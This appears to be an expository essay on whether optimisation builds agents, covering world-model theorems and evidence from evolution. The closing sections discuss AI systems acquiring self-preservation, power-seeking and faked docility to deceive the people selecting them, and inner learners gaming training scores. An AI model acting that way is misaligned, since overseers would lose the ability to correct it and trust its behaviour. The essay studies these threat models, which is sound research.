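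### The good regulator theorem

The oldest well-known result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady by responding to disturbances. People usually remember the theorem as a proof of the paper's title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system.

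However, the mapping can be constant. Suppose a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees in any weather if its vent is shut. A regulator that never opens the vent is optimal and deterministic, so it counts as a "model" of the greenhouse even though it contains no information about it. A theorem can establish that a regulator contains a real model only if it requires performance that a constant policy cannot achieve.

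Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Someone then changes the environment, perhaps by fixing one variable or shifting another, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide well without retraining. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible decision rule. Richens and Everitt proved that if regret is small for every such change, and for every random mixture of changes, then the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the outcome. For small regret, the error in the model is proportional to the regret. The proof works by varying the mixture of changes and finding the points where the agent's best decision flips.

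For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the situation being judged, just as a diagnosis doesn't itself change the patient's condition. It therefore doesn't cover planning, which is about the effects of one's own actions.

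### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues moved to a setting where actions do have effects. The environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s, takes an action a, and arrives in a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

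The agent receives its goal as an input. The simplest goals require some condition to hold now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences that the agent must complete in order, and call the number of goals in a sequence its depth. They also join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will attempt whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence about the probabilities involved.

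The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to some depth n, it only has to satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1 that plays the role of regret.

An example with a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes shows how to extract the model. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can start with action L, push the door ten times and have it open *at most* k times, or start with action R, push the door ten times and have it open *more than* k times. L and R only commit the robot to one alternative. Nothing the robot does afterwards changes how often the door opens, so its chance of success depends only on the first move.

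| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | R |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | R |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | R |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | L |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | L |

An optimal robot switches from R to L at k = 3. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, without watching any pushes. If the goal involved 1,000 pushes, the observer could infer the probability to within about 0.001. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the full table of transition probabilities.

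An imperfect agent blurs the switch. Starting with L at k = 0 would throw away almost the entire chance of success, so even a loose limit on regret rules it out. When the two alternatives are nearly equally likely, choosing the worse one costs almost nothing, and a small δ still permits it. But the band of thresholds where this can happen becomes a smaller share of the total as the number of attempts grows. Richens and colleagues' bound on the error of the recovered estimate P̂ is

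|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest depth at which the agent meets its standard. Depth makes up for a surprising amount of failure. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it keeps that up on every goal to depth 10,001, an observer can still recover a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.022. Rare events are an exception, because an absolute error of that size would swamp a transition with probability 0.001, and the agent need not have learned it.

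Few real agents would meet any such standard on *every* goal, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents fall short. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Longer records produced more competent agents, but at every goal depth tested, all of the agents failed completely on some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

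An agent with only one-step goals, by contrast, does not need a world model. Suppose the robot must open one of two doors with its next push. It only needs to know which door is more likely to open, and it would choose the same door whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50. A ranking of actions is not enough to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues prove the general version, in which the choices of an optimal agent with only next-step goals put no limit on any single transition probability. Goals about repeated attempts are different because they make the agent compare a door's chance of opening with a number, k out of n, instead of only ranking it against another door's chance.

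### Average performance, random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random, meets its standard on every goal and sees the full state of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops these assumptions, though not every result drops all three at once.

Nayebi keeps the state visible and uses the same "at most k, or more" goals, but averages regret over them, drawing the state, action, outcome and threshold uniformly at random. Let the better alternative succeed with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. A policy that picks the worse one with probability w has a regret of w × 4m/(1 + 2m) on that goal. For example, when the probabilities of success are 0.75 and 0.25, the regret is two thirds of w, so a policy with a regret of 0.05 picks the worse alternative 7.5% of the time.

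Regret says little about bets that are close to even. Nayebi therefore picks a cut-off γ, allows the policy to be wrong on every bet with m below γ, and uses regret to limit the mistakes on the rest. An observer estimates each transition probability by adding up, over all thresholds, the probability that the policy bets on "more than k", then subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts n. The mean error of these estimates satisfies

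mean |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√n + δ/c + O(1/n)

with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Here δ is the average regret, and O(1/n) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n. The t/√n term comes from the near-even bets and the δ/c term from mistakes on the others.

With γ = 0.25 (so t ≈ 1.73 and c ≈ 0.67) and an average regret of 0.05, the bound without the remainder is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25, for goals with 100 attempts. With 10,000 attempts it is 0.017 + 0.075, or about 0.09. With one attempt (n = 1) the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict a probability. Nayebi connects this with the weakness of the good regulator theorem, because a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fail when several steps have to be coordinated.

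The 0.075 does not shrink however long the goals become, because an average still allows an agent to be badly wrong on a fixed share of thresholds. A higher γ lowers this floor towards δ, but makes t larger.

Whether 0.09 is a small error depends on the number of states. The probabilities of all the outcomes of an action add up to one, so in an environment with 20 states they average 0.05. Someone who guessed zero for every transition would have a mean error of only 0.05. Similarly, suppose a policy always bets on "at most k" and then acts at random until it has made its n attempts. For large n it bets the wrong way on only about one threshold in twenty, so its average regret is about 0.05 or less, although it uses no information about the environment. At δ = 0.05 and 20 states, therefore, the theorem is true but doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. A constant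 policy undermined the good regulator theorem in the same way. The bound implies that the agent has learned much only when average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

In the part about hidden states, Nayebi does guard against constant policies by requiring the evaluation to include a good share of bets where "yes" is right by a wide margin and a good share where "no" is. The agent sees only observations, and each bet is about what it would observe after a fixed series of actions. An agent with low average regret must bet the right way in most cases where the odds are not close to even. A single bet per event shows only whether the event is more or less likely than not. To recover the actual probability, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeats this for K different odds. The mean squared error of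 the recovered probabilities is then at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the bound is 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose two corridors look identical, and only the agent's earlier turn determines whether there is an exit ahead. If the agent's internal state is the same in both corridors, it must bet the same way in both and be wrong in one of them. It can therefore achieve low regret across such pairs only if its memory distinguishes them. This is the most direct conclusion about internal structure in any of these papers, because it concerns what the agent stores as well as what an observer could calculate. Nayebi derives further results about "modularity" and about internal variables that track the kind of task under way. He compares these variables to the functional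 role of emotions. These results also concern the distinctions that memory preserves, and a network could preserve them without having separate components. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions "never tested by the goals".

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses a different method to extend the 2025 theorem to random policies and hidden states, and still requires the agent to meet the standard on every goal. For random policies, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first move always gets at least half the best possible chance of achieving the goal. Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. For deterministic agents, a choice between a run of r successes and a run of s failures is enough, and the error then falls faster, as log n / n.

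The result for hidden states seems too strong, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, and it is hard to see how such an agent could have learned anything. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The goals also have no deadline, so after its first move an optimal agent can wander at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. Its only real decision is the opening bet, which requires calculating probabilities but not finding a route through the environment. The goals in these proofs can therefore take many steps without requiring any planning. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might make the theorem false.

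### What a narrower system has to contain

Theorems about agents that handle every goal up to some depth do not apply to a translation program or a chess engine, because each does only one job. They can also fail to apply to a system that accepts many destinations. If all its goals have the form "reach this address eventually", random wandering will achieve them, so nobody could recover a map from the system's success.

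Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, weaken the requirement by limiting it to the actions that a situation *affords*, meaning those that would do what the agent intends. A robot hand beside a block can pick it up, while the same hand across the room would close on air. They prove that an agent that plans competently over its afforded actions must encode a model of what those actions do. Its characteristic error again falls as 1/√n, and the theorem requires no knowledge of anything else. This suits a specialised system better, but the agent still has to be competent at long sequences of tasks built from those actions. (Their experiments test something different. A hand-written search that used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks worked better when it considered only afforded actions.)

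The case closest to a narrow tool is in Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, who require optimal performance for only one reward. Their policy has no memory and assigns one action to each state. With S states and A actions there are A^S such policies. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each policy has the same chance of being the best one. Learning which policy is best therefore gives exactly

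log₂(A^S) = S log₂ A bits

of information about the environment. The answer is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for total, discounted or long-run average reward.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. Recording one of five actions for each of 20 states also takes 46 bits, so a table of stored responses satisfies the theorem exactly, and the theorem does not require a model in any richer sense. Harwood and colleagues say that their result concerns the amount of information in a policy and makes no claim about its form. This is mildly good news for someone who hopes that a tool trained on one job will stay a tool, because optimal performance at a single job does not by itself require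 more than a list of heuristics.

### A world model is not yet an agent

An agent-like part has to judge plans by their predicted consequences, but the theorems show at most that an agent has the information needed to predict them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 200,000 of the "at most k, or more" goals with 100 attempts each. A system could store the right opening bet for each goal in a lookup table, using one bit per goal, and then act at random. It would perform optimally on all the goals the proof needs, and an observer could derive an accurate world model from its choices, even though the system never looks ahead and the observer does all the calculating.

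Such a table could not cover every goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A system that handled them all would need a compact general procedure, and planning with a world model is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it is the same as Hubinger and colleagues' argument from compression, and it leaves the same uncertainties about what training can produce.

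The theorems also don't explain where goals come from. In the 2025 setting, someone gives the agent a new goal each time, so the result cannot show that training gives a system a goal of its own. Older "representation theorems" instead fit beliefs and preferences to any sufficiently consistent behaviour. Richens and colleagues share Karnofsky's complaint about such fits, which work even for a policy that acts at random. Their own procedure takes the goal as known, which lets it recover the true dynamics of the environment. A random policy would not contain those dynamics.

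Richens and colleagues conclude more boldly that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Model-free training gives a system neither a model of its environment nor a planning procedure, and some researchers had hoped it would avoid the difficulty of learning a model. The theorem shows that an agent cannot reliably achieve long and varied goals without learning one. Any agent that succeeds across many tasks is therefore likely to have one ingredient of general planning, an accurate world model, which can also be used for goals that were absent from training. But the theorem applies only to agents that are already competent. Richens and Everitt similarly note of their own result that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean that training will succeed in learning one.

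Alignment researchers would most like a proof that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short post in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on his own version. The obvious objection is that a giant look-up table listing what an agent would do in every situation would behave like an agent without planning anything. Garrabrant replied that something has to produce the table, and that the only way to do so might be to run something agent-like. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

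That makes the conjecture easier to defend but less useful for judging a trained network. If gradient descent or natural selection counts as agent-like, a network made entirely of stored rules satisfies the conjecture because of how it was produced, and engineers learn nothing about what it contains. If these processes do not count, the same network could be a counterexample. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, instead proposes that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure, which a few unusual lookup tables would not refute. Proving this would require precise definitions of agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure, and a way to say which systems are typical. The wiki calls the problem "a pre-formal conjecture". Harwood and colleagues treat the need for a world model as one component of the problem, and the theorems have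 made progress on that component.

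## Evidence from biological evolution

The theorems establish what a competent agent must contain, but not whether an optimisation process will produce one. Natural selection is one process that has. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, regardless of the internal mechanism, and over a few billion years it produced organisms with fixed responses, organisms that learn, and one species that plans for almost anything. Arbital's early version of the claim that optimisation builds optimisers relied only on this example, and people still disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

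### Fixed responses, learners and one planner

A seedling bends towards the light without having to learn that light is good for it. Animals also inherit such responses, such as pulling a limb away from something painful or blinking at a puff of air. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes natural selection as a slow form of learning. Ancestors with these reflexes were more likely to survive and breed, so their descendants have them from birth.

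Most known animal species can also learn during their own lives, according to Krause, Hollis and Papini in *Perspectives on the Evolution of Learning and Memory Mechanisms*. Even a small brain is enough. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, fruit flies repeatedly chose between options whose chances of reward changed between blocks of trials. After each change, the flies needed 15 to 20 trials to settle into a new pattern of choices. They also switched options much more often than they would have if they had just repeated rewarded choices and dropped unrewarded ones. Both results suggest that the flies were tracking rewards over many trials.

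A fly can act on an expected reward, which is a prediction of sorts, without working out what its choice will lead to. Learning of this kind therefore does not pass the working test for an agent-like part.

Human brains do pass this test. They build abstract models of the world, use them to try out possible actions, and choose plans whose results may be decades away. They do this for farming, chess, lawsuits and space flight, none of which shaped the brain while it was evolving. Some other animals seem to plan in narrower settings, but no other known species plans across such a wide range of activities.

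Staddon, in *Adaptive Behavior and Learning*, connects such differences with the niche an animal lives in. In a simple niche, mechanisms that make little or no use of an animal's past can produce surprisingly intelligent behaviour. As the niche grows more complex, the right behaviour depends more and more on the animal's past, though people still need reflexes too. This raises the question of which kinds of complexity make the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks.

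### When learning pays

In 1991 the ecologist David Stephens concluded that learning should evolve when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one, as *On the Evolution of Learning* reports. If the world never changed, an animal could inherit the right answer and would gain nothing by learning it again, and if the world had no pattern at all, there would be nothing to learn.

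Suppose a forager makes 100 trips in its life. Food is either red or blue, only one colour is nourishing, and the forager gains one unit each time it picks that colour. An animal with a fixed preference picks the same colour every time. A learner picks at random for its first 10 trips, gaining 5 units on average, and then sticks with the nourishing colour, gaining 90 more. Growing and running its brain uses 20 of these 95 units, which leaves 75.

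| When the nourishing colour changes | Fixed preference | Learner, after the cost of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 75 |
| At random between generations | 50 on average | 75 |
| At random on every trip | 50 on average | 30 on average |

Learning wins only when the colour changes between generations but stays the same within each one. If the colour never changes, selection will have produced the right preference long ago, and the learner gives up 25 units to discover what its rival was born with. If it changes on every trip, whatever the learner finds out is already out of date, and the learner has also spent resources on its brain.

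In that case, a fixed preference does even worse than the averages suggest. It earns 100 in some generations and nothing in others, and an animal that earns nothing leaves no descendants to benefit from the good years.

Other versions of the example show how narrow the range of conditions that favour learning can be. If red is the nourishing colour in more than three quarters of generations, a fixed taste for red earns more than 75 on average, which is higher than the average for learning. With the same 10 trips of sampling and the same brain, an animal that makes fewer than 50 trips in its life does better on average to guess a colour at birth. If the colour changes at random every 20 trips, a learner that samples afresh each time still does slightly better than a fixed taste, earning 55 against 50, but it does worse if the changes come more often than about every 17 trips.

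Hubinger and colleagues' toy model has much the same structure as the forager example. Generations with different nourishing colours correspond to task instances that need different policies, and one brain serves them all. The forager example also requires what the learner discovers to stay true for long enough to be useful, a condition the toy model leaves out. For AI, this suggests that training is likely to favour a learned learner, which improves at a new task while its weights stay fixed, when each episode has its own rules and they stay the same throughout.

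### Tests on flies and simulated foragers

Theorists broadly agree that the predictability and timescale of change determine when learning evolves. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, explain that this is hard to check because comparing living species means guessing what conditions their ancestors experienced, and because different models use different definitions of "change".

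Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by controlling the change themselves. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) kept populations of fruit flies for 30 generations and varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how far the best action stayed fixed. Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, rather than on either alone, as the theory predicts.

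A further experiment made either smells or colours a reliable guide for 40 generations. Flies became better at learning about whichever cue had been reliable for their population, an effect biologists call prepared learning. Dunlap, who published work on this question with Stephens in 2014, told the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, where Dunlap was a professor, that earlier explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking" (UMSL, 2014). Rats also show prepared learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* notes that they readily connect illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound.

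Prepared learning matters for the step from narrow systems to general agents because selection for learning can succeed completely and still produce a specialist. The flies, for example, evolved a readiness to learn the particular things that had been useful to their ancestors.

A third experiment on flies fits the theory less neatly. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, selected flies for where they laid their eggs, on an orange medium or a pineapple one. In each population the same choice was right in every generation, so by the forager example learning should have been a waste. Yet the populations that could use past experience to decide which medium to avoid evolved better learning. One possible reason is that an inborn preference takes generations to form, and learning helps in the meantime. The chance to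 learn also affected the inborn preference itself, speeding up its evolution in flies selected for pineapple and slowing it down in flies selected for orange. (Biologists discuss such interactions between learning and inheritance under the name of the Baldwin effect.)

*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) describes a simulation very like the forager example. Each of 1,000 animals has a network of ten nodes that predicts a food's quality from a cue such as its colour. Each animal lives for 500 steps. It spends some of them sampling food and adjusting its network, and the rest eating whichever of five items has the highest predicted quality. Animals that gather more energy have more offspring, which inherit the starting network, the length of the sampling period and the rate of learning, with occasional mutations.

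When the environment changed in every generation, the animals typically evolved to sample for about 17 steps. When it changed only slightly, once in a hundred generations, they often lost the ability to learn, and inherited networks did just as well without learning. Learning was also less likely to evolve in animals that lived for 50 steps than in those that lived for 500. These results agree with Stephens.

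But Kozielska and Weissing had to fix the sampling period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations and let it evolve only afterwards. A random starting network gains nothing from sampling, so the period could otherwise shrink to zero before the network became good enough to benefit from it. This is a very simple case of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. Kozielska and Weissing also wrote the learning rule themselves, and evolution only tuned it. The simulation therefore shows when selection will keep and adjust a learning ability, but provides little evidence about how selection might produce one in the first place.

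Eliassen (2009) modelled foragers that decide when to leave a patch of food, and found that learning was most efficient where patches gave reliable evidence of their quality and the environment varied little. The conditions in which learning was most valuable were partly different. Learning can therefore be very valuable in an environment where it is difficult.

### A slow check on a fast learner

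Natural selection is an inefficient way to improve any particular decision. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern compares it to running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions, gets one bit of information at the end, and can't tell which decisions mattered. The only way to learn more is to start many businesses and see which habits are more common among the survivors.

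Methods that evaluate individual decisions learn much more from each trial. Gwern cites a comparison on Atari games in which reinforcement learning needed a third to a tenth as many samples as an evolutionary method. PILCO, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can balance a pole on a moving cart after as few as 10 attempts, while standard reinforcement learning can struggle to do so in 10,000. However, PILCO needs more computation and can't handle problems much more complicated than the pole.

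Gwern proposes that many successful systems combine a slow outer loop with a fast inner one. The outer loop selects on outcomes that nobody can fake, such as death, bankruptcy or a failure to reproduce. The inner loop learns quickly from more plentiful signals but may be learning the wrong thing. In biology, a person's brain decides what to do this afternoon, without any involvement from natural selection. But if a type of brain keeps deciding badly, its lineage dwindles and others replace it, so the outer loop acts as a backstop for the inner one.

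Engineers at DeepMind built a system of this kind to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. Each of 30 agents learned by reinforcement from the points it scored during matches. Points come often enough to learn from, but an agent can score many and still lose the match. So a second process replaced agents that lost too often with mutated copies of better ones. The mutations could change how much each kind of point counted toward an agent's reward, so selection for winning also shaped the rewards from which the agents learned.

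This account gives a good reason why a slow optimiser would benefit from building a faster one, but less reason to expect the faster one to plan. Gwern describes a network trained in a T-shaped maze where the reward occasionally switches between the left and right arms. A network with memory can learn to follow the reward, and in principle the best way to do so is to consider every possible sequence of future observations. In practice, Gwern suggests, the network may simply count its recent failures and change direction after a certain number, in which case it has learned to learn but contains no planner.

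A brain that plans needs checks that work faster than natural selection, and Gwern thinks pain is one of them. A neutral warning would leave the decision to the planner, which may be wrong. Ordinary pain works partly because people can't switch it off. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to build artificial pain for people who had lost the feeling in their hands and feet, using gloves and socks that warned them when pressure or heat became dangerous. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When Brand's team added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

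Training only partly resembles this arrangement. A lineage dies out regardless of anyone's judgement, whereas a training score is an engineer's estimate of good performance, and an inner learner may find ways to score well that the engineer would hate. The outer loop also usually stops when training does. Natural selection corrects lineages over many generations but does not correct an individual brain during its lifetime, so a person can give up having a family to do mathematics, and selection will respond, if at all, long after the work is finished.

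### Possible, but how common?

Human evolution shows that an optimiser that selects only on results can produce a general agent. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens. Every living lineage has been under natural selection for as long as ours, yet bacteria, fungi, plants and nearly all animals have not become general agents. The amount of selection therefore cannot explain the difference. The outcome must have depended on what selection rewarded and which improvements were available, as the toy model also suggests.

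Evolution's one success is also a biased sample. Only general agents can ask how general agents arise, so any who ask will find at least one case in their own ancestry. This would be true whether evolution produced such agents on many planets with life or on one in a trillion.

The low proportion of species that plan is weak evidence of how many networks will plan when trained for jobs in which planning helps. A plan would do an oak little good because it can't go anywhere, whereas an engineer who trains a network to schedule a factory has deliberately picked a job in which planning is useful. Learning from reward looks like a more common outcome of evolution, since many animal species do it, but those species share ancestors, so a million learning species may represent only a few separate origins.

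### Who designs the learner

Many critics reject the comparison between evolution and AI training altogether. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues against a specific version of it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and reason about almost anything, as people can.) In this version, engineers run an automated search, the search does most of the design of an inner algorithm, and that inner algorithm is an AGI without further help from the search. Byrnes expects any two of these three conditions to hold, but not all three together.

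In Byrnes's preferred analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write. A lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. The only counterpart to natural selection is the engineers, who design the learning algorithm on purpose.

Byrnes argues for this partly from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed thousands of generations of machines and keep the ones that flew. He also argues that automated search suits algorithms that take little computing to run but are far too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take enormous amounts of computing to run but rest on a few simple principles that people can understand. People wrote all the many components of the learning algorithm behind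 the StarCraft program AlphaStar, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

Language models are a difficult case for this argument. Byrnes concedes that OpenAI's GPT-3 could be called a learning algorithm in a sense, because its later layers use what its earlier layers have picked up from the text, and that automated search produced this ability. He doubts that this is enough for AGI, because a person thinking hard about a new question keeps changing what they know and building on the changes, whereas GPT-3's weights stay the same while it answers. The case against his doubt is stronger now than it was then. The urn and Markov-chain experiments showed training producing general learning procedures, and current models write out long chains of reasoning and build on them without any change to their weights. This is no longer a minor exception, but how far it can substitute for changing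 the weights is still an open question.

Even if Byrnes is right about who designs the learner, training can still produce agents. In his analogy, training corresponds to a human lifetime, and people learn to plan things like a business or a siege during their lives. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning can produce a chain of reasoning just as it produces a sequence of actions. He also expects that giving a system the right inner goals will be very difficult under either analogy.

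His picture weakens the argument about tools, though. The brain-like system he has in mind contains a learning algorithm that engineers designed to build a world model and take far-sighted actions, so they set out to build an agent. If AGI arrives this way, the evolution of the human brain is no longer a precedent for planning that emerges without anyone intending it.

### The bottleneck in passing on knowledge

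Some alignment researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become capable in many fields at once while the methods for keeping them aligned fail. They often point to human history, because human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that growth to a bottleneck that AI does not share.

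Animals learn all their lives, but nearly all of what they learn dies with them. Only the genome passes to the next generation, and it changes slowly. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of it accumulated. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would improve about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, human brains had been improving gradually, and the leap came when people could pass on more of what they learned.

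AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope says that to reproduce the human leap, they would have to deliberately create an inner learner, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Attempts at two-level training have used far smaller ratios. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on its inner loop as on its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

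Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to an ever-wider supply of things to learn from, not to some small change in the brain. On this view, a planner trained on one narrow job would need much broader experience, not just better planning, to become a general agent. Language models get that experience because they train on a large share of what human culture has written down.

This fits with Byrnes's account of why civilisation took so long, in which early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody had ideas to share. Neither explanation accounts for why only humans escaped the bottleneck on such a scale, since other animals die with their knowledge too. Culture explains why human abilities then grew so quickly, but human brains must already have been unusual for the escape to begin.

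Pope concludes that forecasts of how quickly AI will develop should not draw on evolution. He still thinks AI could progress rapidly in other ways, such as by AI systems contributing to AI research, which has already begun, or seeking out useful training data for themselves. His argument about the speed of the human leap is persuasive, but it does not change the more basic fact that natural selection had built powerful learners inside animals long before culture existed. The bottleneck could matter only because animals already had these learners.

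### What selection acts on

Drexler makes a different criticism in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). He thinks people imagine advanced AI as a kind of creature because every intelligence they have known descends from creatures. An organism has to survive long enough to reproduce, as all its ancestors did for billions of years. Each of its capacities either helped with this or came along with something that did.

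In AI development, gradient descent keeps weights that do better on training tasks, and researchers keep architectures, training procedures and data that produce useful systems. Unlike natural selection, neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. An engineer can store a model, copy it, run it for one question or merge what many copies have learned, so a model needs no drive to preserve itself. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to have what he calls responsive agency, meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when somebody gives them one.

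He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. They learn from text written by people who value their lives and seek power, and can imitate those patterns when the context calls for it. He also lists reinforcement learning in an environment as one way goal-directed behaviour can arise. He thinks these tendencies depend on particular training choices, so engineers can change them more easily than they could change a drive that organises the whole system. He worries more about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them.

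Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings a survival instinct with it. But an agent-like part doesn't need a survival instinct, and the argument gives no reason to think that training won't produce one without it, such as a route planner that does nothing to preserve itself.

Drexler also argues that the two sides have different burdens of proof. Those who fear autonomous AI must show that all sufficiently capable systems become dangerous agents, while he only has to show that some designs do not. This is a fair reply to people who say that disaster is inevitable, but the existence of safe designs does not refute the more modest claim that hard optimisation *tends* to build agents. It would still matter which designs companies choose and how often training them goes as intended.

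### Wild animals or domestic ones

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems. His argument is more about which systems people or machines will copy and spread than about what happens to the weights during training. Boudry and Friederich explain his argument and respond to it in *The Selfish Machine*.

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, the variations must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems in a competitive economy seem to meet all three. Natural selection usually favours selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or where favours are returned. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will exist between people and much more capable machines, so he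 expects selfish, power-seeking systems to outcompete others. They could also evolve very quickly, since a generation of software can be far shorter than a human one.

Gwern's essay supports the point about copying. Companies vary and the bad ones go bankrupt, yet companies in general do not steadily improve the way bred animals do. Gwern attributes this to a successful company's inability to copy itself faithfully. An AI system can do so, and in this respect AI is better placed to evolve than the companies that build it.

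Boudry and Friederich accept that AI might satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding satisfies them too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, because an animal that attacked people was likely to be killed or kept from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. At present people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so those systems count as domesticated. They say Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then reaches a conclusion that follows only for blind selection in the wild.

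They add that AI development is only loosely Darwinian in other respects. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, which organisms can do only to a limited extent, and they make large design changes with some idea of what will happen. Even when companies compete, selection is not blind as long as customers and engineers do the choosing. None of this makes AI safe, because people can select for aggression, as they have with fighting dogs, and an army could breed an AI to kill.

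The most serious objection is that a clever system might recognise which traits its designers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection is circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to deceive anyone for selfish reasons. They add that for deception to be part of a Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

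The charge of circularity is fair against Hendrycks's argument taken by itself, but it has less force if the first trace of selfishness can come from somewhere else. A system that plans towards almost any goal may find that staying switched on helps. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this well-known argument aside. Domestication also has a weakness, which Darwin noticed in a passage they quote: a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders and training scores both select on results, so convincingly faked docility would pass.

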